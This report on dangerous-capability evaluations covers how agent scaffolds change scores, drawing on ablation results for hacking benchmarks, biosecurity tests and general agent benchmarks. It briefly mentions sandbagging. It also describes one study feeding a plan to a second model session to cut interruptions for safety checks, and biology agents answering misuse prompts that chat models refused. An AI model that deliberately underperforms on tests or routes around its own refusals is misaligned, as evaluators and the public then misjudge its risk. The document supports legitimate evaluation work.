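# When Scaffolding Makes AI Agents Worse at Dangerous Tasks: What Capability Evaluations Can and Cannot Conclude

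## What is a scaffold, and what does removing or adding a part of it measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so testers usually place it in a scaffold, which is software that supplies instructions, memory and tools and lets the model take one action after another. Many engineers call this software a harness. Testers add parts to a scaffold to try to raise the model's score, but sometimes the score falls.

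*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 40 capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), hacking puzzles in which the solver exploits a security flaw to obtain a secret string, the flag. The model solved 17.5% of the puzzles when it could type commands into a Linux terminal and 15% when it also had a web-search tool, a difference of one puzzle.

The model was the same in both runs, and the two scores are consistent with either of two explanations. Perhaps the model is less dangerous than people feared, since it could not do the job even with internet access. Or perhaps the tester built the second agent badly, and a more patient attacker would get a better result from the same model.

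### How a model becomes an agent

A basic scaffold is a program that calls a model in a loop. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built a simple one around GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a shell command. The scaffold runs the command on a virtual machine, appends the command and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. The run ends when the model returns an answer or a stopping rule applies, for example because the model keeps repeating itself.

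Zhang and colleagues write the same cycle as three operations:

- response, action = Act(memory)
- new state, observation = Execute(old state, action)
- new memory = Update(memory, response, observation)

The "state" is the condition of the computer the agent works on, and the "memory" is the text the model reads at each step. The model runs inside Act. The scaffold decides what the memory contains, which actions are valid and when to stop, and these choices can matter a lot. In the Cybench agent, the memory held the opening prompt and the last three responses and observations, so a password found in step two would be gone by step six unless the model had copied it into its notes.

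Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, specify that the harness excludes the model's weights, its training data and the environment the agent acts on. They acknowledge that this boundary is blurring because developers now train some models together with particular harnesses. Some authors use "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. Gertler and colleagues found that the two phases overlap in practice, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

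A component is one separable part of a scaffold. Researchers have not agreed on a list of components (Gertler and colleagues count eight, Guo and colleagues six), but a few recur in experiments.

**Memory** carries information from one step or session to the next, as a notes file, a searchable store or a running summary. Agents need it because the loop keeps producing text and a model can read only a limited amount at once. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a test across linked sessions, task completion dropped from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an active memory system with a model that relied only on a long prompt.

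**A planning step** has the model break the task into sub-goals. It may be just a paragraph in the prompt, or the scaffold may keep a task list outside the conversation.

**A reasoning prompt** asks the model to write out its reasoning before it commits to an action or an answer.

**Tools** are programs the model can call, such as a terminal, a browser, a Python interpreter, or a search engine. Each one comes with a description the model has to read and a format it has to follow.

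**Self-review**, which many papers call reflection, asks the model after a step to assess what just happened and whether it went wrong.

**Several cooperating copies** of the model divide the work. Kinniment and colleagues built one agent that could hand a subtask to a new copy of the model, which started with an empty history and sent messages back. In other designs, the copies criticise each other's answers.

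Less visible parts of a scaffold also affect scores. A time limit can cut off a slow network scan, and a sandbox, which isolates the agent's code from other systems, can block a connection the solution needs.

### Why testers look for the best performance

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A developer tests the model, compares the result with the threshold, and decides whether to add the safeguards. If the test understates what the model can do, someone else may discover the missed capabilities when those safeguards aren't in place.

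For this reason, the tests are meant to measure the best a model can do, whereas an ordinary product benchmark might measure typical performance. Elicitation is the effort to draw out that best performance with prompts, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better elicitation. This gap can be large. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

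METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of developers' policies by a non-profit evaluator, found that evaluations under these policies are meant to elicit a model's full capabilities, before deployment, during training and afterwards. The European Union's more detailed Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but it binds developers who sign it to specific practices. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the relevant appendix requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. The examples include scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning.

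*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published policies. One policy promises to "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", and the graders gave it 50% on this point. They objected that "seek" expresses an intention rather than a commitment, and that the developer had not shown its elicitation was comprehensive enough to match what attackers would try.

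Evaluators also have to separate ability from willingness. Commercial models refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal looks like a failure in the scores. Kinniment and colleagues replaced refusals by hand with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue from there. Developers can instead test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Neither method rules out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

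Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes the model's weights. A prompting-only test uses prompts and scaffolds to elicit a model's abilities, without fine-tuning. Kinniment and colleagues ran such a test and expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents from the same models, even if the training did not target the abilities they tested.

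### Two quantities that are easy to confuse

Let S(M, A, T, B) be the score of model M in scaffold A on tasks T with budget B. The budget includes the number of attempts, the number of steps per attempt, and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one run. Results from multiple attempts are often reported as pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k independent attempts. The GPT-4o figures above use the best of three attempts, each with at most 15 turns of the loop.

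If M, T and B stay fixed and only A varies, the resulting spread in S is the model's scaffold sensitivity. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses a similar set-up to improve agents. It keeps the model and its tools fixed, changes the code around them, and compares versions by their success rate on a set of tasks.

A scaffold ablation changes a single component c. It estimates

S(M, A with c, T, B) − S(M, A without c, T, B).

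If the difference is negative, the component lowered the score in that scaffold, on those tasks, at that budget.

A decision about safety needs something closer to

max S(M, A, T, B), over all scaffolds A that an attacker or user might build.

Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their own results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". They wanted assessments to consider the most powerful agents that people might create from a model, including agents that depend on later advances in scaffolding. Nobody can compute this maximum over scaffolds directly, because most of them do not exist yet. It also excludes fine-tuning, which replaces M with a different model.

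An ablation measures the difference in performance between two existing scaffolds. A tester can know that difference to within a point and still have a poor idea of the maximum performance across the large, open-ended set of possible scaffolds.

### Taking a part out and putting a part in

Ablations come in two designs. A leave-one-out test removes one component from the full scaffold, while an add-one-in test adds one component to a bare scaffold. The two designs can give different results for the same component, even on whether it helps.

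Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The test used 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one document. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer. In this example, the bare scaffold has only tools, and the two components are a reasoning prompt and self-review.

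| Scaffold | Single run | Mean of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools + reasoning prompt | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools + self-review | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools + both | 0.271 | 0.220 |

In the single run, adding the reasoning prompt to the bare scaffold lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217, an effect of −0.067. Removing it from the full scaffold also lowers the score, from 0.271 to 0.212, so its contribution by that test is +0.059. Self-review shows the same pattern, with an effect of −0.072 when added to the bare scaffold and a contribution of +0.054 when measured by removal from the full one. An evaluator would report that both components hurt if they ran only the add-one-in test, and that both help if they ran only the leave-one-out test.

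The arithmetic behind this is short. Write S(0) for the bare scaffold, S(c) and S(d) for the scaffolds with one component added, and S(c, d) for the scaffold with both. The add-one-in effect of c is S(c) − S(0), and its leave-one-out effect is S(c, d) − S(d). Subtract one from the other and what remains is

S(c, d) − S(c) − S(d) + S(0),

which statisticians call the interaction. It is zero when each component contributes the same amount whatever else is present, and then the two designs agree. In the single run it is 0.126, large enough to turn both negative effects positive.

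Over ten runs the signs stay the same, but the interaction shrinks to 0.045, and the leave-one-out effect of self-review is only +0.005, well inside the variation between runs. Liu also found that a formula with no interactions predicted the scores of left-out combinations better than one with an interaction for every pair. The table is therefore good evidence that the two designs can give conflicting results, but weak evidence about these two components. It also shows how simplifying a scaffold one part at a time can miss a better version. Each single removal from the full scaffold lowers the score, so the search stops there, even though the bare scaffold scores higher in both columns.

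Components that duplicate each other cause a different problem. Suppose either of two search tools raises a score from 10% to 30%, but using both also gives 30%. Each tool is worth 20 points by the add-one-in test but nothing by the leave-one-out test. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper on dividing credit for investment returns, gives a similar example in which leave-one-out assigns zero to both parts.

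Leave-one-out can also overstate how much parts contribute. In *Harness^2* (2026), an automated process raised a scaffold's average score on office, web and coding tasks from 72.4 to 80.8, a gain of 8.4 points. Removing the prompt-related parts, the stored skills or the scripts lowered the score by 1.5, 5.3 and 3.7 points respectively, a total of 10.5. Some of the excess may be noise, but it would also arise if some parts work only together, because removing either one eliminates their joint benefit, so the total counts it twice. The experiment also did not repeat the improvement process after each removal, so the remaining parts were not adapted to the change.

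A factorial design separates a component's own effect from its interactions by testing combinations of components. A full design needs many scaffolds, because k components make 2 to the power k combinations, hence Liu's 32. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) shows a compromise that tests fewer combinations of four components. A suitably chosen core set of eight of the 16 combinations keeps each component's average effect from being confused with interactions between pairs.

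The result in any of these designs depends on the starting scaffold. *AEL* (2026) studied agents that learn over repeated episodes. Removing self-review from the chosen scaffold lowered the score from 2.13 to 1.68, and every component the researchers added also lowered it, one of them by 1.72. An already tuned scaffold is likely to behave like this because it already includes the changes that would have helped.

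Testing a system "without c" can mean deleting the component, replacing it with a weaker version, or leaving it in place with different instructions. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared such interventions on systems of several cooperating agents. Deleting an agent reduced success in 91% of cases. Replacing the model behind it had much smaller effects, and 46% of them were improvements. Rewriting its prompt improved success in 61% of cases. On a programming benchmark, deleting the agent that wrote the code lowered the success rate by more than 0.6 in some systems, while giving the same agent a better prompt raised it by 0.02 to 0.03.

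## In which tests of dangerous abilities have added components lowered the score?

The clearest published case is Cybench, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4o solved one fewer task when it could search the web. In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same 40 tasks in four scaffolds. Both models are now obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because the same component helped one model and hurt the other, and because the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the scoring method.

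### Cybench

The tasks come from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. Without hints, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, so the scaffolds' results on complete tasks differed only on the easier ones.

In the starting scaffold, a structured shell, the model fills in five fields each turn: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought about what to do next, a log of earlier commands, and a command to run in a Linux terminal. The action-only scaffold keeps only the command. The pseudoterminal scaffold keeps all five fields but types the model's text into a live terminal session, so the model can stay logged in to a remote machine or keep a program open between turns. The web-search scaffold keeps the five fields and also allows search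 queries.

Zhang and colleagues scored agents in three ways. For the full-task score, the agent receives only the task and has up to 15 turns to find the flag. In guided runs, the scaffold gives the agent a series of questions that break the task into steps, such as which file contains the account credentials, with five turns for each. The guided score counts only the answer to the last question, which asks for the flag. The subtask score is the average share of all the questions that the agent answers correctly. Every figure below takes the best of three attempts.

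| Scaffold | GPT-4o, full tasks | GPT-4o, guided | GPT-4o, subtasks | Claude, full tasks | Claude, guided | Claude, subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured shell | 7 (17.5%) | 9 | 40.1% | 7 (17.5%) | 7 | 51.1% |
| Action only | 5 (12.5%) | 6 | 44.4% | 6 (15%) | 7 | 49.5% |
| Pseudoterminal | 4 (10%) | 8 | 27.1% | 8 (20%) | 11 | 49.1% |
| Web search | 6 (15%) | 8 | 42.1% | 8 (20%) | 8 | 49.9% |

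On full tasks, GPT-4o solved three fewer with the pseudoterminal and one fewer with web search than it did in the structured shell, while Claude solved one more with either. The two models tied in the structured shell, but Claude solved twice as many tasks as GPT-4o in the pseudoterminal. Most of these differences are only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Counting the best of three attempts instead of a single attempt was enough to raise GPT-4o's score in the structured shell from five tasks to seven.

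Zhang and colleagues suggest that a live terminal or a search engine lets a model do more if it uses them thoughtfully, but that the added complexity can get in the way. Their logs support this well for the terminal. In the pseudoterminal, a command runs only if the model ends it with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. On an easy task called Urgent, GPT-4o did this correctly throughout one attempt. In another attempt it left the newline out, the terminal sat idle, and the model wrote that something was wrong with the environment. It took eight more turns, over half of its 15-turn limit, to send a command that ran, and then it went back to leaving the newline out.

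Claude formatted its commands consistently and made good use of the live session. On the hardest task, it started a network scan that was too broad to finish, interrupted it, and ran a narrower scan that found the server. In the structured shell, a similar scan ran until it timed out. Neither run captured the flag, but Claude's guided score rose from 7 tasks to 11 in the pseudoterminal, the largest gain in the experiment. One of those 11 tasks had taken the fastest human team just over two hours.

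There is less evidence on web search. Zhang and colleagues describe a guided run in which GPT-4o searched for the setting that controls administrator access, found a relevant discussion and worked out the answer. They also describe Claude using search to learn a better way to communicate with a server from Python. These runs show how search can help, but they don't explain why GPT-4o completed one fewer task with it.

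The reflection, plan and thought fields had a mixed effect. Removing them lowered GPT-4o's full-task score from 17.5% to 12.5% but raised its subtask score from 40.1% to 44.4%. An evaluator who reported only one of these scores could conclude that written reasoning helps GPT-4o or that it hurts, depending on the score.

One task in the logs shows how the fields can help. The flag was in two pieces, and the agent with a reflection field recognised that it had decoded only part of it. The action-only agent submitted an incomplete or wrong flag in all three attempts. But the action-only scaffold also removed the log of earlier commands, and the agent's memory held only the last three turns. In another task, the action-only agent kept rerunning the same script and rereading the same files. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of reasoning from the value of a record of past commands.

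GPT-4o's reasoning fields are one of several cases in which the full-task score and the subtask score moved in opposite directions. Each model has three variants to compare with the structured shell, and this happened in four of those six comparisons. Claude's subtask score fell slightly with both scaffolds that helped it solve more full tasks. The full-task score is the closer measure for a threshold about attacks that a model carries out alone. The guided score is more relevant if an attacker has enough skill to break the job into steps, and the pseudoterminal lowered GPT-4o's result on that measure by one task instead of three.

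### Security agents whose components helped

Later papers on hacking agents mostly report that components raise the score. This may partly reflect selection, because the papers usually test components by removing them from an agent that its builders have already tuned. Zhang and colleagues, in contrast, added a pseudoterminal to a simple scaffold to see whether it would help.

*Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built from several copies of one model, each with a different job. One copy plans the attack, another checks each proposed command, a third runs it in an isolated environment, and a fourth interprets the result. A long-term memory stores vulnerability patterns, strategies and working commands from earlier tasks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full agent solved 59.1% of Cybench. The score fell to 50.0% without memory, 52.3% without the check on commands,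 and 17.5% when the agent could not run anything.

The same removals lowered the score on two other benchmarks. On BountyBench, which uses vulnerabilities from real software, removing memory cut successful exploitation from 60% to 40%. On CyberGym, where agents reproduce vulnerabilities in large codebases, it cut success from 31.5% to 22.6%. Since removing memory lowered the score on all three benchmarks, the effect is unlikely to be luck. Small differences deserve less weight, because some of the Cybench percentages, including 59.1%, do not correspond to a whole number of its 40 tasks.

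Removing five components from this agent, one at a time, lowered its Cybench score by amounts that add up to 73 points. That is more than the whole agent scored, so the losses must overlap. The other components depend most on the ability to run commands. Without it, the agent scored only slightly better than the model alone, which got 13.6%.

The memory result also depends on what the agent has stored beforehand. He and colleagues gave their agent a starting collection drawn from security databases and human experts, and let it carry lessons from one task to the next. In a separate CyberGym experiment, agents that started with an empty memory did worse at first and gradually closed the gap. A test that starts with an empty memory and runs only a few dozen tasks could therefore miss most of the benefit an attacker would get from using the same agent for months.

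He and colleagues also report a scaffold that did worse than no scaffold. VulTrail is an existing system in which several agents argue in a mock court over whether code is vulnerable. With VulTrail, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 7.5% of BountyBench's exploitation tasks, compared with 12.5% with a plain prompt. On CyberGym the figures were 3.1% and 8.3%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro showed the same pattern on both benchmarks. VulTrail is designed to find flaws and can't run code, so it was a poor choice for tasks that require a working attack. The comparison also tests a whole scaffold rather than one component. Still, judging these models by their VulTrail scores would have underestimated what they could do with a single prompt.

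How much a component helps also depends on the length of the task. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a plain terminal and added three components in turn. The first was a set of 38 security tools with clear descriptions and searchable documentation. The second was a planner that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and abandons those that look hopeless. The third was a database, kept outside the prompt, of the machines, passwords and weaknesses the agent had found.

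| Scaffold | XBOW (104 web tasks) | PentestGPT benchmark (13 machines) | GOAD (5 machines on one network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain terminal | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tools added 14 points on XBOW and nothing on GOAD, a simulated company network. Deng and colleagues explain the difference using 200 failed runs of earlier agents. In some, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or got the syntax wrong. In others, it had what it needed but lost track of a password, gave up on scouting too early, or spent too long on a dead end. XBOW tasks usually take one to three steps, and better tooling resolved 68% of the XBOW failures. GOAD attacks take five to ten steps across several machines, and 79% of the failures persisted regardless of the tools.

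This account fits the table, although each gain on GOAD is a single machine. Deng and colleagues added the components in only one order, so the table doesn't show what memory would do without the planner. A planner that abandons hard paths may also give up on one that would have worked, so a test could understate the agent's dangerous abilities. The full agent failed to break into only one machine on the PentestGPT benchmark. That machine used an undocumented protocol, and the planner dropped the path after three failed attempts. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty estimate can't distinguish a hard problem from an unfamiliar one.

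They also argue that many older components compensate for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Five earlier agents scored between 27% and 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed only from 12 points to nine, though it halved as a share of the lowest score. They expect tool use to become more reliable as models improve, which should make drops like the one missing newlines caused with GPT-4o rarer.

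Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, provide results for all four combinations of two components. One component retrieves notes from past competition write-ups. The other is a better working environment, with live network connections, a stronger tool for reading compiled programs, and hints about common mistakes. They used GPT-4 Turbo on 200 tasks from a university competition:

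- neither component: 8 tasks solved
- retrieval only: 8
- better environment only: 13
- both: 18

Adding retrieval led to no additional solved tasks in the plain environment and five more in the better one. A tester who added notes to a basic terminal would have concluded that the model didn't benefit from extra knowledge, when the obstacle was that the model couldn't act on it there. The score without either component comes from another team's agent, so comparisons with it are less controlled than the others. On InterCode-CTF, an easier set of 100 tasks, both components helped in every combination.

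Reasoning helped in a small study with older technology. *RedTeamLLM* (Challita and Parrend, 2025) tested GPT-4o on five deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, all rated easy, with and without a separate reasoning stage. In that stage, one session of the model analyses the situation and writes a plan, which another session carries out. The study compared the best of five runs in each condition by how many steps of the published solution the agent completed. Reasoning improved the result on four machines and made no difference on the fifth. On two of the four, the agent went from one completed step to four.

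Reasoning had a less consistent effect on the number of commands, cutting it by 37% to 68% on four machines and nearly quadrupling it on the other. Challita and Parrend observed that without the reasoning step, the agent regularly stopped to ask for permission. They pass the plan to the second session as if the model had already written it, partly to reduce interruptions for safety checks. Some of the gain may therefore come from the agent's greater willingness to continue, not from greater skill. They also built memory, planning and plan correction, but did not evaluate them.

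Removing basic tools has had a milder effect. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), researchers removed Python, terminal and text-editor tools from agents working on Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Scores fell only slightly, because the agents usually found another way to do the same thing, though one model struggled more without the terminal tool. The researchers suggest uninstalling Python in future tests, since removing a tool from the scaffold leaves the program on the machine. Removing more had a clearer effect on the agent in *OpenSage* (2026), which writes its own tools. On 300 CyberGym tasks, its performance fell when the developers replaced its tools with a raw terminal, and fell further when they also disabled its ability to create other agents.

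### Different scaffolds and more reasoning

The most recent comparison found little difference in success between scaffolds, but large differences in effort. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can get a program past the security software on a Windows computer. It compares two small models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, in three widely used coding scaffolds: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Each combination had 18 runs. GLM succeeded in 15 with every scaffold. DeepSeek succeeded in 17 with Codex CLI and Claude Code, and in 16 with OpenCode.

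Yuan and colleagues conclude that the better scaffold depends on the model. This is barely visible in the success rates but clear in the number of repair attempts. Moving from Codex CLI to Claude Code cut GLM's repair attempts from 212 to 34, while DeepSeek's rose from 3 to 12. A test that allowed each model only a few repairs might therefore have recorded a drop in ability that would have disappeared in a longer run.

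They also varied the models' reasoning effort, a setting meant to control how much a model reasons before it acts. GLM succeeded in 11 runs at low effort and 14 at both medium and high. DeepSeek succeeded in 16 or 17 runs at every setting and did best at low effort. But the setting is an imperfect measure of reasoning, since GLM's successful runs averaged 5,400 reasoning tokens at low effort and only 1,500 at high effort. The results therefore suggest that turning up the setting may not help, but they are weaker evidence that more reasoning doesn't help.

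Deng and colleagues found a more consistent benefit when they turned on extended thinking in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They tested each model with five agents on three benchmarks, and thinking did not lower the score in any of the 45 comparisons. On XBOW it usually added between six and ten points. Their tasks and models differ from those in the Windows study, and turning thinking on is a larger change than raising it from medium to high.

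### Biology, chemistry and other domains

Published ablations on dangerous tasks are much easier to find in cybersecurity than in other fields. One likely reason is that a program can score a hacking task by checking whether the agent produced the flag. In biology, a test may need expert graders or laboratory work, and researchers may withhold details for safety.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) measures what agents can do on tasks relevant to biosecurity, and AI companies already use it to test models before release. Its main finding is that models match or exceed experts on some tasks. We can learn a lot from this about what a model and its scaffold can do together, but not how much any component contributes.

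*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) comes closer to a scaffold comparison. Its researchers sent prompts from ten categories of possible misuse to two biology agents and three ordinary chat models, and graded the responses from 0 to 3 by how harmful they were. The agents consistently scored 2 or 3, and the chat models mostly scored 0. The researchers take this as evidence that a scaffold can make a model help when it would otherwise refuse, but the evidence is weak because the agents and the chat models are different systems. The scale also measures willingness to help, so even testing the same model with and without a scaffold would not show whether the scaffold makes it more capable.

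*ChemToolAgent* (2024) is the nearest example in chemistry, though it doesn't involve weapons. It compared an agent with chemistry tools against the same models without them. The tools greatly improved performance on specialised tasks but gave no advantage on general chemistry questions, where the agent more often failed through subtle mistakes in reasoning. A chemical-weapons evaluation could contain both kinds of task, and a single average would hide the difference.

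The cybersecurity results are a poor guide to which components would help with self-replication, fraud or persuasion. A persuasion test has no terminal, so an agent can't fail it by forgetting a newline. An agent that must keep itself running for weeks would probably rely on memory far more than one solving a 15-turn puzzle.

The table lists the main comparisons. The direction shown is the effect of having the component, even when the researchers measured that effect by removing it.

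| Study | Model | Component | Direction | Size | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Web search | Lower | 17.5% → 15% | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Pseudoterminal | Lower | 17.5% → 10% | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reflection, plan, thought and log | Higher on full tasks, lower on subtasks | 12.5% → 17.5%; 44.4% → 40.1% | 40 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Web search or pseudoterminal | Higher | 17.5% → 20% with either | 40 |
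| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory | Higher | 50.0% → 59.1% | 40 (Cybench) |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Check on commands | Higher | 52.3% → 59.1% | 40 (Cybench) |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Running commands | Higher | 17.5% → 59.1% | 40 (Cybench) |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Tools | Higher | 54% → 68% | 104 (XBOW) |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Tools | No change | 2 → 2 machines | 5 (GOAD) |
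| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Planner, then memory | Higher | 2 → 3 → 4 machines | 5 (GOAD) |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieval, plain environment | No change | 8 → 8 tasks | 200 |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieval, better environment | Higher | 13 → 18 tasks | 200 |
| Challita and Parrend | GPT-4o | Reasoning step | Higher on 4 machines, no change on 1 | Up to 3 more steps on two machines | 5 |
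| Yuan and colleagues | GLM-5.3 Flash | High instead of low reasoning effort | Higher | 11 → 14 successes | 18 |
| Yuan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | More reasoning effort | No gain | 16 or 17 successes at every level | 18 |

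## How much does the choice of scaffold change scores on agent benchmarks in general?

Researchers have compared scaffolds more thoroughly on ordinary agent benchmarks, such as fixing software bugs or answering questions that need web research, than in tests of hacking ability. The effect of the scaffold varies a lot. Switching scaffolds moved a model's score by 28 percentage points in one experiment, but in another it usually changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same agent.

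### A controlled comparison on GAIA

For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds and published predictions before collecting any data. GAIA questions require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. The experiment used 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts at each question.

The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is the basic loop of reasoning and acting. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, gives one model the three roles of breaking up the task, carrying out the parts and reviewing progress. The third has the model write a complete plan without using tools, then hands the plan to a fresh session that carries it out.

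Starace predicted a gap of at least 10 points between the best and worst scaffold for at least one model, and found several gaps that large. The largest was on the harder questions (Level 2), where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct.

That figure depends on whether crashed attempts count as wrong answers. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the client software couldn't read, which crashed the attempt. This mainly affected the two planning scaffolds. Opus's Level 2 gap is 14 points if the crashes count as wrong answers and 28 if they are left out. Counting them lowers the planning scaffolds' scores for a fault that lay elsewhere, but leaving them out may inflate those scores if attempts at harder questions were more likely to crash.

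The ReAct agent also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, both planning scaffolds have about the same advantage over ReAct for Opus, so most of the 28 points comes from the comparison with unequal tools. This experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from planning and how much from the search tool.

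The two planning scaffolds did have identical tools, and they differed most clearly on the easier questions (Level 1) with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models. It scored only 22.6% when it had to write the whole plan first, which was 23 points below its score with its best scaffold and clearly below its scores with both of the others.

Starace also predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, which seems plausible because a capable model should be able to organise its own work. The table lists the Anthropic models from weakest to strongest and gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold in percentage points, excluding crashed attempts.

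| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Level 2 | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction held at Level 1 and failed at Level 2, possibly because Opus already scored 83% on Level 1 with ReAct, which left other scaffolds little room to improve. Across companies, too, a model's strength is a poor guide to how much the scaffold matters. GPT-5.5's gap was 4 points at Level 1 and 6 at Level 2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 6 and 17. However, *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that weaker models were more sensitive to their scaffolds on a benchmark called Harness-Bench. I would treat the question as open, so evaluators still have to test any claim that a model is now good enough that the scaffold hardly matters.

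The GAIA result is also harder to apply to current models because Starace turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which had been part of the plan, due to its cost. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may replace thinking that a reasoning model would do anyway. If so, the gaps would shrink with reasoning on. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on 45 hard software bugs with reasoning on and off. Turning it off lowered the model's score by 11 points in one scaffold and raised it by 2 and 3 points in two others. These differences come from only a few tasks, but they suggest that scaffold comparisons made without reasoning may not carry over to models that use it.

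### Do polished coding scaffolds beat simple ones?

Companies put a lot of engineering into products like Claude Code and Codex, so an evaluator with a home-made scaffold might miss abilities that ordinary customers can use. METR tested this concern in a February 2026 note. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. METR usually measures it with one of two scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model suggest several possible actions and rate them before each step.

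METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To estimate the uncertainty, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so the two were nearly tied. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant.

METR had preliminary evidence that Opus did better with ReAct than with Triframe and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with the better of two general scaffolds. The result is reassuring about METR's measurements of these two models, but it doesn't imply that any reasonable scaffold would have produced the same result.

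The time horizon for Opus with Claude Code barely changed when METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens per run instead of 8 million, even though the results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million.

The transcripts suggest other reasons why the products didn't win. In one run, Opus made a four-step plan in Claude Code, realised only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. In more than one run of a task that limited queries to a function, it used up most of them with an automated script that didn't print the results. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Both products are mostly used with a person checking in, but nobody does this in METR's tests. METR acknowledges that its versions of the products had minor flaws and that GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might benefit more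 from Codex. It doubts that switching to that model would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling could matter a lot near a capability threshold.

Public leaderboards can give a different impression. Guo and colleagues point to entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where GPT-5 scores 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI. But Mini-SWE-Agent gives the model only a shell tool, so it is a much sparser baseline than Triframe, and the entries don't come from one controlled experiment. Codex could beat a minimal scaffold on some tasks and still fail to beat a more elaborate scaffold on others.

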